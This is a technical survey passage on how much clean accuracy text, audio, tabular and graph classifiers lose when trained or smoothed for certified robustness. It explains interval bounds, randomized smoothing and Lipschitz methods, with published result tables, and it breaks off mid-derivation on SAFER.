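# The accuracy cost of certified robustness in text, audio, tabular and graph models

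## What is a robustness certificate, and how is its accuracy cost counted?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine learning model gives the same prediction for an input and for every altered version of that input in a stated set. Researchers began to look for such proofs because a small, well-chosen change to an input can flip the prediction of a trained classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes), even when a person would see no change in meaning. They call inputs altered in this way adversarial examples. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a classifier correctly labeled a movie review as negative, but labeled it positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered".

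Certified models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs than uncertified ones. An extreme case shows why robustness and accuracy conflict. A classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust but useless. Jia and colleagues considered a milder version, in which the model would treat any two interchangeable words as the same word. This was unworkable because chains of near-synonyms would have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

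Most measurements of the accuracy lost to certified robustness come from image classification. Fewer studies cover text, audio, tables and graphs, and most of the changes an attacker can make to these inputs differ in kind from changes to images.

### Certificates and attacks

An input's perturbation set contains the unaltered input and every altered version for which the certificate must hold. A classifier scores each class and predicts the one with the highest score. Its margin on a correctly classified input is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes certification as a search for the smallest margin in the perturbation set. If that margin is positive, no alteration in the set can change the prediction.

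For neural networks the exact search is NP-complete, so in practice the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Most methods therefore compute a lower bound on the smallest margin. A positive bound completes the proof, but a negative one is inconclusive, because an adversarial example may exist or the bound may be too loose.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation in the stated set changes the prediction. A wrong prediction does not count even if it is proven stable, so certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Where perturbations have a size, the certified radius is the largest size for which the proof holds.

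Surviving an attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a certificate, because an attack that fails to find an adversarial example doesn't rule out that a better one would succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defenses that had seemed to work. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the worst perturbation, while certified accuracy is a lower bound.

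Jia and colleagues measured both bounds on IMDB, a collection of movie reviews. They attacked each review with a genetic algorithm, which kept 60 altered versions and mutated and recombined them over 40 rounds. The median review has 10³¹ permitted variants, so the algorithm tests almost none of them. The results below are for a convolutional network, which processes short runs of neighboring words.

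| Training method | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Training with randomly altered copies added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified training | 75.0% | 74.2% |

In the middle row, the true figure could be between 0.3% and 35.2%. In the last row, the two bounds are nearly equal. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

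### What may change in each type of data

In text, the most common perturbation set is made up of synonym swaps. Jia and colleagues allowed each word up to eight replacements, chosen by closeness in a numerical space of word meanings that keeps antonyms apart, and discarded swaps that had too low a probability in context under a language model. The attacker may swap every word at once. Another perturbation set limits the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Counted in characters, "film" is one edit away from "films" and two away from "firms". Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) certify text classifiers against such changes in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*.

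Some researchers certify robustness over sentence embeddings instead of the text itself. An embedding is a list of numbers, computed by a language model, that represents a sentence's meaning. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark whose designers generated rewordings of each sentence, computed their embeddings and drew the smallest box around them in 30 dimensions. The verifier must prove that every point in the box gets the same class. This proof doesn't cover a faithful paraphrase if its embedding falls outside the box.

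Audio is closer to images, because a recording is a long list of numbers, the waveform, and the attacker adds a small amount to each. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) limits the change by the signal-to-noise ratio, 20·log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖) decibels, where ‖x‖ is the magnitude of the recording and ‖δ‖ is that of the added noise. The study tests its defenses with attacks. At 20 decibels the noise has a tenth of the recording's magnitude, and at 40 decibels it has a hundredth. For a given ratio, a quieter recording is therefore allowed proportionally less noise.

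For tabular data, the perturbation set is usually a box that gives each numerical feature its own interval, such as an applicant's income plus or minus 5%. The closest example in the 2026 verification competition is a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Its robustness tests shift between 2 and 16 of the inputs by 5% to 40%. The network predicts a number, so it has no class to preserve and no classification accuracy.

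A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, for example scientific papers joined by citations. Each node may carry features, such as which words occur in the paper. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies nodes or whole graphs by passing information along the edges. The attacker may flip a limited number of features between 0 and 1, or add and delete a limited number of edges. Because the GNN passes information between nodes, flipping a single feature of one node can affect the predictions for many nodes around it.

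Most of these sets are discrete, unlike those for images, where an attacker who may brighten a pixel by 2% may also brighten it by any smaller amount. There is no halfway point between the words "found" and "discovered", between a citation being present and absent, or between two categories in a table column such as occupation. Waveforms and numerical columns are the exceptions.

The standard certification tools were built for continuous changes to inputs of fixed length. Applying them to text means enclosing the separate permitted texts in a continuous region, and the proof must then hold for every point in that region, including points that correspond to no text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show that if an attacker may replace one character at any position with any other, the box that encloses all the results also encloses every possible text of that length, and no useful classifier gives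 them all the same label. Insertions and deletions cause a further problem because they change the input's length.

### Three families of methods

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with a lower and an upper bound on each input number and computes, layer by layer, bounds on every activation (intermediate value) in the network. It proves the prediction robust if the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class. This takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction. The bounds can be loose, however, because IBP ignores the relations between activations and so allows for combinations of extreme values that no real input produces. This looseness tends to grow with depth. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that the bounds can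 be quite weak for networks in general but become tight when training pushes the network to adapt to them.

Randomized smoothing replaces the model's single prediction with a majority vote. An ordinary model, called the base classifier, classifies many randomly altered copies of the input, and the most frequent class wins. For continuous inputs the alteration is usually Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the base classifier picks the winning class with probability at least p, where p is above one half, Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote cannot change for any perturbation of Euclidean length less than

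R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 90% gives a radius of about 0.64 and a share of 99% gives about 1.16. The argument looks for the worst base classifier consistent with the observed share. That classifier turns out to divide the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the input a distance d toward the boundary lowers the winning share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half exactly as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Since this worst case could occur, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone.

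The true p is unknown and must be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false radius. If the lower limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Sampling also limits the radius. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, p could still be slightly below 1, so the largest certifiable radius is about 4σ. A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more of the input, so the vote is wrong more often on ordinary data. Text and graphs need other kinds of random alteration and other formulas.

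Lipschitz methods use a bound, called a Lipschitz constant, on how much a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the right class leads by a margin of 2.4 and each edit can move the margin by at most 1, two edits cannot change the prediction. In general, the certified radius is the margin divided by the constant, rounded down when changes come in whole edits. Once the constant is known, computing the certificate takes only one ordinary prediction. A common way to get the constant is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds, but for a normally trained network the product is usually far too large to prove anything. Developers therefore hold the constant down during training, often to 1, which rules out functions that respond sharply to small differences. Some of those functions may be the accurate ones, since a single edit such as adding "not" can reverse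 the meaning of a sentence.

### Training for a proof, or verifying afterwards

Running a verifier on a finished model doesn't change its weights or predictions, so its clean accuracy stays the same, but the verifier often proves very little. Jia and colleagues' normally trained network classified 89% of reviews correctly, but the verifier certified only 0.1%. Even a better verifier could not have soundly certified more than 7.9%, because an attack had already reduced the network's accuracy to that level. For the network trained on randomly altered copies of reviews, up to 35% of predictions might be stable, but interval bounds could confirm almost none of them.

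Exact verifiers do better on small networks. Li and colleagues estimate that they can handle about 10,000 neurons in practice for normally trained models and about 100,000 for models trained with certification in mind. Verifiers have since improved, and the 2026 competition included an image network with 138 million parameters, though some of its tests alter only a single pixel. The competition's text benchmark uses a network with only about 4,000 parameters. This network takes finished sentence embeddings as input, so the proof does not cover the large language model that produces them.

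The alternative is certified training, which minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss over the perturbation set. Loss measures how wrong a prediction is. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) contrasts this with adversarial training, which runs an attack during training and teaches the model the right answer on the inputs the attack finds. Adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the same worst-case loss. It tends to preserve more clean accuracy but produce networks that are hard to certify. Many recent methods for images combine the two, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes certified training as significantly reducing standard performance.

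Randomized smoothing doesn't fit either description neatly. A developer can smooth a finished model without changing its weights, but users receive the result of the vote, which may differ from the model's own answer. A base classifier trained without noise may not classify noisy copies well, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy data. Abstentions also complicate the count. On ImageNet, a large image collection, their smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of inputs when the vote used 100 noisy copies and on 1% when it used 10,000. If an abstention counts as an error, the reported clean accuracy depends partly on how many copies the researchers used.

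### The choice of baseline

The accuracy cost is the clean accuracy of a normally trained model minus the clean accuracy of the certified model, in percentage points. The definition must also specify which normally trained model is used. In a hypothetical case, the best available model for a task reaches 90% clean accuracy, but no known method can certify it. A simpler architecture that can be certified reaches 86% clean accuracy with normal training and 80% with certified training. Its certified accuracy after certified training is 70%.

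| Comparison | Figures | Difference | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model and certifiable architecture, both normally trained | 90% and 86% | 4 points | Restriction to that architecture |
| Normal and certified training of that architecture | 86% and 80% | 6 points | Certified training |
| Clean and certified accuracy of the final model | 80% and 70% | 10 points | Gap in proof |

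The accuracy cost is 6 points against the same architecture and 10 points against the best available model. The first figure is useful for comparing training methods, and the second for a company deciding whether to replace its current system. Subtracting 70 from 90 would overstate the loss as 20 points, because the final model still classifies 80% of ordinary inputs correctly, though it lacks a certificate for an eighth of those.

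An attack can show how much of the gap between clean and certified accuracy comes from predictions that can be flipped. Jia and colleagues' certified network had a clean accuracy of 81%, an accuracy under attack of 75.0% and a certified accuracy of 74.2%. For roughly 6 points of the gap, the attack found a substitution that flips the prediction. Less than one point is undecided, because the attack found no such substitution and the certificate could not rule one out.

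Their 8-point drop in accuracy, from 89% to 81%, is measured between networks of the same type trained with and without certified training. It leaves out any accuracy lost by using that type of network, and they listed provable robustness at state-of-the-art clean accuracy as an open problem. The size of that additional loss depends on the method. Smoothing works with any base classifier, so it need not restrict the architecture. Interval bounds and related methods favor shallow networks, and Li and colleagues report that such methods could certify nothing useful beyond about ten layers.

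The measured accuracy cost depends as much on the certified model's settings as on the baseline. Jia and colleagues minimized a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and its worst-case bound, and could trade clean accuracy for robustness by varying the weight. A single published figure shows the result of only one such choice. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched the settings of several image methods far more thoroughly than earlier work had. In one comparison, an older method gained nearly 6% in clean accuracy over the best published result, which is as much as the accuracy lost to training in the invented case. They also found that the common practice of choosing settings on the test data makes results look better than they are. Certified models for text, audio, tables and graphs have been studied less and tuned less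 thoroughly, so some of their reported accuracy costs may be higher than necessary.

### Points lost and growth in errors

Accuracy loss is usually reported in percentage points, but these can rank results differently from growth in the error rate. Suppose certification takes one model's accuracy from 96% to 92% and another's from 70% to 63%. The second model loses more points, 7 against 4, but its error rate grows by less than a quarter, from 30% to 37%, while the first model's doubles, from 4% to 8%. For a spam filter that handles a million messages a day, the second model's loss means 70,000 additional mistakes a day and the first model's 40,000, so points rank the models correctly by additional mistakes. If staff have to review every mistake, though, the first model's loss doubles their workload, while the second's increases it by less than a quarter.

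Of the two tasks that Jia and colleagues studied, movie reviews had the larger loss by both measures. Clean accuracy there fell by 8 points, and errors rose by about 73%. On the other task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, and errors rose by about 24%. The measures are more likely to disagree when one of the baselines is close to perfect, because a loss of one or two points can then double the error rate. Readers can calculate both measures if a paper reports the clean accuracy of both models, but not if it reports only the difference.

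## How much accuracy do interval bounds cost a text classifier?

In the main published comparisons, training a text classifier with interval bounds lowered clean accuracy by 0 to about 8 percentage points compared with normal training of the same architecture. On a given task, the loss tends to grow with the number of changes the attacker may make. All these figures come from small networks, because interval bounds become too loose to use on deep ones such as the pretrained language model BERT.

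### From synonyms to a range of scores

A neural network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. An attacker who may replace "movie" with "film" or "movies" chooses among three points in the vector space. Jia and colleagues enclose these points in the smallest axis-aligned box, which runs in each coordinate from the lowest value among the permitted words to the highest. Each word in the text gets its own box, and together the boxes cover all combinations of swaps, so the combinations don't have to be listed.

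The boxes then pass through the network one operation at a time. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds a constant. Its output is highest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits. For weights a, constant b and inputs between l and u, the center μ and half-width r of the output interval are

μ = a·(l + u)/2 + b and r = |a|·(u − l)/2.

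Suppose a review has two words, each represented by a single number. The permitted word swaps keep the first number x₁ in [0.8, 1.3] and the second number x₂ in [−0.2, 0.4]. The classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and labels the review positive if the score is above zero. The lowest possible score is 2(0.8) − 0.4 = 1.2 and the highest is 2(1.3) + 0.2 = 2.8. Since the lowest score is above zero, no permitted swap can make the label negative, and the positive label is certified.

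Activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never decrease as their input rises, so applying them to the two ends of an interval gives the new bounds. For example, ReLU turns [−1, 2] into [0, 2].

Products take slightly more work to bound. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text word by word and carry a memory forward, multiply the values in that memory by "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each value to keep. The smallest and largest products always occur at the ends of the two intervals, so it is enough to multiply the four pairs of endpoints. If a value lies in [−1, 2] and its gate in [0.5, 0.9], the product lies in [−0.9, 1.8]. Attention layers, which compute how much weight to give each word, use sums of such products.

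Attention also uses the softmax function, which converts scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A word's weight is highest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the other scores are at their lower limits. With two words that each score between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. These limits are exact for each word separately, but together they allow both weights to be 0.73, which would add up to 1.46.

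Boxes also avoid grouping "good" with "bad" through a chain of near-synonyms, the problem that made the simpler method of treating all interchangeable words as one word fail. Each box encloses only a word and its own substitutes, so the boxes of neighboring words can overlap while the words at the far ends of the chain stay apart.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Interval bounds ignore how values depend on each other. In the example above, suppose the network's first layer computes h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and its second layer computes the score h₁ − h₂. The x₂ terms cancel, so the score equals x₁ and lies between 0.8 and 1.3. Interval arithmetic puts h₁ in [1.2, 2.8] and h₂ in [0.4, 1.5], then subtracts them as if they could vary independently. The resulting interval, [−0.3, 2.4], is more than five times as wide as the true range. Because it includes negative scores, the bounds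 cannot certify the label, even though the label cannot change.

Each further layer can add more of this slack. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) took small, normally trained transformers (networks built from attention layers) and measured how far one word's vector could move before interval bounds failed to prove that the label would stay the same. For Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the average distance was 0.00031 with one layer, 0.00000022 with two and 0.0000000007 with three. On both of their datasets, each added layer shrank the distance by a factor of roughly 300 to 1,400.

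An LSTM adds a step to its calculation for every word, so a long text has the same effect on the bounds as a deep network. *STR-Cert* (2024), a study of models that read text in images, found that the share of certified predictions fell more steeply for models with LSTM decoders than for a transformer that predicts all the characters in parallel.

### Training against the worst case

Certified training gives the network a reason to avoid such slack. Jia and colleagues minimize

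(1 − κ) · normal loss + κ · worst-case bound,

where the worst-case bound is the highest loss that the intervals allow for any combination of swaps, and κ is between 0 and 1. At κ = 0 this is normal training. They used 0.8 for movie reviews and 0.5 for sentence pairs. Standard gradient methods can minimize this sum, although each pass through the training data takes two to four times as long as in normal training.

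In the two-layer example, a network that used x₁ directly would give the same scores with a tight bound. Training can find such networks, but it also penalizes accurate networks with loose bounds.

Jia and colleagues start training with boxes shrunk to a single point and enlarge them gradually. When they used full-sized boxes from the start, certified accuracy on held-out reviews fell from 72.5% to 67.6% for a convolutional network (CNN) and from 62.5% to 43.7% for an LSTM.

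The word vectors matter even more. Standard pretrained vectors for a group of synonyms may lie along a diagonal, and a box around a diagonal is mostly empty space. Jia and colleagues therefore pass each vector through a small learned layer before drawing the box, so that training can rearrange the synonyms to fit a box better. Without this layer, or with the box drawn before it, they could not get a CNN above 52.2% certified accuracy on a task where guessing is right about half the time. After certified training, the boxes were smaller than those around the original vectors for 78.2% of words with substitutes, compared with 54.5% after normal training.

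A network could get certificates that mean little by basing its predictions only on words that have no permitted substitutes. Words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary have none, so Jia and colleagues removed them all from the reviews. However, 24,389 words inside the vocabulary have no substitutes either, and a certified network may still rely on them more than a normal one would.

### Movie reviews and sentence pairs

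Jia and colleagues trained three types of network on the IMDB movie reviews and two on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For SNLI, the network predicts whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the attacker may change only the second sentence. A bag-of-words model adds or averages the word vectors and ignores their order. The paper gives clean accuracy for only two of the five networks.

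| Task and network | Clean, normal training | Clean, certified training | Under attack, certified training | Certified accuracy, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag-of-words | – | – | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| IMDB, CNN | 89% | 81% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | – | – | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, bag-of-words | 83% | 79% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | – | – | 73.7% | 72.4% |

Length may partly explain why accuracy fell 8 points on reviews but only 4 on sentence pairs. Reviews can run to hundreds of words, which gives the attacker many more words to swap. Under attack, normally trained bag-of-words models correctly classified 40.5% of sentence pairs but only 9.6% of reviews.

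The LSTM has the lowest certified accuracy, 11 points below the CNN. Failed proofs at test time explain little of this gap, since the LSTM's certified accuracy is at most 1.7 points below its accuracy under attack. The trained LSTM is less accurate, perhaps because loose bounds over long texts gave it a poor training signal. Its recurrent structure does not in itself prevent high certified accuracy. In a separate test, Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to judge whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between. It reached 100% certified accuracy, but the sequences had at most ten words.

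The certified CNN classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, while the normally trained one reached 89% on reviews it had never seen, so overfitting does not explain the certified CNN's 8-point loss. Making the network deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that the permitted swaps may act as heavy noise, but they note that a big enough network should still fit the training set. They think better optimization or tighter bounds might raise training accuracy. If so, part of the 8-point loss comes from the method and not from robustness itself.

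Jia and colleagues also plotted the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack by varying κ, the weight given to the interval bound in training, from 0.01 to 1. Adding 1 to 64 randomly altered copies of each training review did not produce high robustness at any level of clean accuracy. The curve does not show certified accuracy because interval bounds may be loose for networks trained with a small κ.

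When the attack changed a correct prediction by the certified CNN, the network's original confidence was usually low. It was above 70% in only 14% of such cases, compared with 92% for the normally trained network. The attack also either succeeded against the certified network with a couple of word swaps or failed completely, whereas against the normal network it often built up its effect over many words.

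### A limit on the number of changes

An attacker who may replace every word is very strong. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) limits the attacker to changing at most δ words or characters. Boxes around each word fit this limit poorly, because they include texts in which every word has changed at once.

Huang and colleagues instead enclose the permitted texts in a simplex, the equivalent of a triangle in many dimensions. One corner is the original text. Each other corner represents one possible swap, but lies δ times as far from the original as the swapped text does. If x₀ is the original text's vector and p is its vector after the swap, the corner is x₀ + δ(p − x₀). When δ = 3, a text with three swaps in different places is the average of the three corresponding corners, so it lies inside the simplex.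 An affine layer's outputs over a simplex reach their extremes at the corners, so Huang and colleagues can get the first layer's bounds by passing each corner through the layer and taking the lowest and highest results.

Suppose a value in the first layer depends on five words, and swapping any one of them can move the value by at most 0.1. Boxes bound the total change at 0.5, while the simplex for δ = 3 bounds it at 0.3, the true maximum for three swaps. But the simplex isn't always tighter. If one word can move the value by 0.3 and the other four by 0.02 each, the true maximum for three swaps is 0.34. Boxes give 0.38, while the simplex gives 0.9 because it counts the influential word three times.

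After the first layer, the method uses ordinary intervals. Each value's interval covers the case where all three swaps fall on the words that value depends on. Later layers add these worst cases together, so the limit on total swaps has less effect in the deeper layers.

Huang and colleagues tested networks with a single convolutional layer on two datasets. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains sentences from movie reviews, labeled positive or negative, and AG News contains news articles on four topics. Word swaps came from a database of paraphrases, and character swaps imitated typing errors by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. In the table below, the attacker may make three changes on SST and two on AG News. "Adversarial" means training on the swaps found by HotFlip, an attack that searches for the most damaging changes. The last column gives the share of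 texts for which the network classified every permitted variant correctly. Huang and colleagues checked these variants one by one.

| Task | Training | Clean | Under attack | All variants correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, characters | Normal | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| | Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, words | Normal | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
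| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | Certified | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, characters | Normal | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| | Certified | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

Compared with normal training, training with interval bounds lowers accuracy by 5.6 points for SST characters, 3.1 for SST words and 1.9 for AG News. Errors grow by 28%, 20% and 18% respectively. The size of the perturbation set does not predict this order. An AG News article has up to 722 variants with a single typo and an SST sentence has up to 206, yet the loss is smaller on AG News, possibly because many words in an article indicate its topic, while the sentiment of a short sentence can depend on one word.

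### What the exhaustive check revealed

On SST characters, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less than a point and gave 74.9% accuracy under the HotFlip attack, slightly more than certified training. However, an exhaustive check showed that the adversarially trained network classified all variants correctly for only 25.8% of sentences. HotFlip had missed the damaging typos for almost half of the test set. In one case, it did not find the change from "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times", which reversed the prediction. For the certified network, the attack and the exhaustive check gave the same accuracy.

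On SST words, by contrast, a sentence has at most 5,136 variants and the attack misses little. The adversarially trained network was right on all variants for 74.6% of sentences, 1.9 points behind the certified network, and its clean accuracy was 3.3 points higher. Checking every variant also proves whether a prediction is robust, so anyone willing to run up to 5,136 predictions per sentence could get certificates for the adversarially trained network without losing any accuracy.

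Checking every variant quickly becomes impractical as the attacker is allowed more changes. With three typos, a single SST sentence can have 1.4 million variants, and Huang and colleagues could not complete the check for more than two typos on AG News. Interval bounds take as much computation as two predictions, regardless of the number of changes. The accuracy loss from certified training is therefore easier to justify for large perturbation sets, where attacks are also least informative.

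Huang and colleagues also tried word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms closer together and push antonyms apart, which shrinks the simplex. Interval bounds could then verify up to 33.2% more sentences, with the largest gain for a normally trained network and one swap. Clean accuracy fell slightly.

### LSTMs and edits that change the length

Swaps leave a text's length unchanged, so each position can have its own box, but deletions and duplications shift all the words that follow. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) handles such edits with ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification). Since an LSTM reads from left to right, variants that begin with the same words have the same state up to that point, and ARC computes it only once. It then groups states by the number of words read and edits used, and encloses each group in one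 interval. If some variants give values in [1, 2] and others in [10, 12], the joint interval is [1, 12], which includes values that no variant reaches. Computation grows only linearly with the length of the text.

Zhang and colleagues trained LSTMs with these bounds on SST. The attacker could make two kinds of edits, up to two of each. Stop words are common words such as "the" and "of". A bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions.

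| Permitted edits | LSTM, clean | LSTM, certified | Bidirectional, clean | Bidirectional, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 84.6% | – | 83.0% | – |
| Stop-word deletions, synonym swaps | 82.5% | 72.5% | 83.5% | 70.9% |
| Duplications, synonym swaps | 80.2% | 55.4% | 80.2% | 59.8% |
| Stop-word deletions, duplications | 82.6% | 69.4% | 82.6% | 66.2% |

The change in accuracy ranges from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of half a point. That gain is only about nine of the roughly 1,800 test sentences, so it is best read as no measurable drop. A version that reads sentences as grammatical trees and sorts them into five classes lost about 4 points from a baseline of 50.3%. Its certified accuracy was only 17% to 31%, although an exhaustive check found that it classified all variants correctly for 38% to 42% of sentences. Much of that gap comes from loose bounds rather than fragile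 predictions.

The same study gives the clearest evidence that training against a stronger attacker lowers accuracy more. Zhang and colleagues retrained Jia and colleagues' bidirectional LSTM on IMDB to withstand swaps of any number of words, and measured a clean accuracy of 76.8%. In the same setup, networks trained with ARC reached 87.7% when trained to withstand one swap and 86.3% when trained to withstand two. Most of the 11-point gap between one swap and unlimited swaps must therefore come from the larger perturbation set or the looser bounds that go with it. Certified accuracy against two swaps was also higher for networks trained against two swaps, at 71.0% compared with 64.8% for the network trained against unlimited swaps.

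Tighter bounds are available for LSTMs, but their benefit is limited. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) explains that POPQORN, an earlier verifier, encloses the products in the gates between sloping planes instead of fixed limits. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ARC on 100 SST sentences with up to three swaps. For a normally trained LSTM, POPQORN certified 28% and ARC 5%. For an LSTM trained with ARC, POPQORN certified 22% and ARC 67%. The comparison is rough because POPQORN crashed on 45% of the sentences for the second network and had to cover a larger region than the actual synonyms. It also took 12.7 minutes per sentence, while ARC took 0.17 seconds. Training calls the verifier many thousands of times, so POPQORN is too slow to replace intervals there.

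### Transformers

Interval training has not worked for large language models. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, applied it to BERT and obtained no usable certificates, because the intervals grew exponentially with depth. A shallow CNN trained the same way reached 68.6% certified accuracy on IMDB, lower than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues reported, probably in part because Zhao and colleagues did not use a language model to filter out implausible swaps.

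This failure increases the accuracy loss for anyone who would otherwise use BERT. Zhao and colleagues report clean accuracy above 92% for BERT on IMDB. Someone who replaced it with Jia and colleagues' certified CNN, which reaches 81%, would therefore lose at least 11 points, at least 3 from giving up BERT and 8 from certified training. The total is approximate because the two studies prepared their data differently. Zhao and colleagues kept BERT. They used interval bounds only for a shallow network in front of BERT and randomized smoothing for the rest, which raised certified accuracy to 76.5%.

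Other researchers have looked for bounds that stay tight through attention layers. Shi and colleagues bound each value above and below by linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. In the two-layer example, this keeps the information that x₂ appears in both h₁ and h₂, so the terms cancel and the score gets its true range of [0.8, 1.3]. Products need an approximation. If x is at least lₓ and y is at least l_y, then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and so

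xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·l_y.

The right-hand side is linear and can be passed to the next layer. With these bounds, the certified radius for one word in a Yelp review averaged 0.48 for a one-layer transformer, over a thousand times the interval result, but only 0.07 for a three-layer one. The nearest real word that changed the prediction was about 1.0 to 1.1 away in each case, so the certified radius fell from 48% of that distance to 7%. These averages come from only ten sentences per dataset.

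Clean accuracy on Yelp was 91.5% with one layer and 91.6% with three, and on SST it was 83.2% and 83.9%. For small transformers trained from scratch, using one layer instead of three therefore lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. BERT's advantage over such networks may come more from its pretraining on large amounts of text than from its additional layers. Shi and colleagues did not use pretraining because they considered pretrained models too hard to verify.

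*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) represents each value as a center plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ = 1.05 + 0.25e₁ and x₂ = 0.1 + 0.3e₂, and the e₂ terms cancel in the second layer. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), the method also uses the fact that softmax weights add up to 1, which interval arithmetic ignores. Its certified radii were on average 28 times larger than those of earlier methods. The method was also the first to certify transformers on long texts in which the attacker may replace every word with any of its synonyms.

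*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) seeks more precise bounds for transformers that classify sentiment. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which certifies findings about a network's inner workings, uses a property of layer normalization, a step that rescales the values in a layer. After rescaling, d values have an average of zero and squares that add up to d, so none can exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value. This cap stops the bounds from growing without limit as layers are added, but it is loose. For 128 values, the cap is about 11.3, while their typical size is 1.

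All of these tighter methods for transformers verify models that are already trained, so they don't measure how much certified training would reduce accuracy. *Position* (2025) notes that interval bounds are more general and that linear relaxations are usually tighter. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, interval bounds are at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods. There appears to be no published figure for how much clean accuracy a text transformer loses when it is trained this way. The attempt by Zhao and colleagues suggests that a model as deep as BERT would need tighter bounds first.

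## How much accuracy does randomized smoothing cost a text classifier?

In most published tests, randomized smoothing lowered the clean accuracy of pretrained text classifiers by 0.2 to about 14 percentage points relative to the unsmoothed model. Spam filters lost almost no accuracy, while review sentiment classifiers lost the most. The method works with any base classifier, including BERT and similar models that are too deep for interval bounds.

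For text, researchers usually swap, mask or delete random words instead of adding Gaussian noise. The certificates all rely on the fact that some randomly altered copies of an attacked text are identical to copies of the original, so the attacker can change the classifier's votes only on the rest.

### Random synonym swaps

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives each word a set of up to K replacements with similar meanings. To make a copy of a text for the vote, it replaces each word with a random member of that word's set.

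If an attacker replaces "movie" with "film", the copies change only to the extent that the two words have different replacement sets. The overlap q is the share of one set that also belongs to the other, taken for the synonym with the least overlap. With an overlap of 0.9, one can pair the random draws for "movie" and "film" so that they give the same word 90% of the time. When the attacker changes several words, all the draws agree with a probability of at least ∏q, the product of the overlaps. Only the remaining copies can get a different label. In the worst case the correct class loses a vote share of 1 − ∏q and its strongest rival gains as much, so the prediction is certified if

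vote margin > 2(1 − ∏q).

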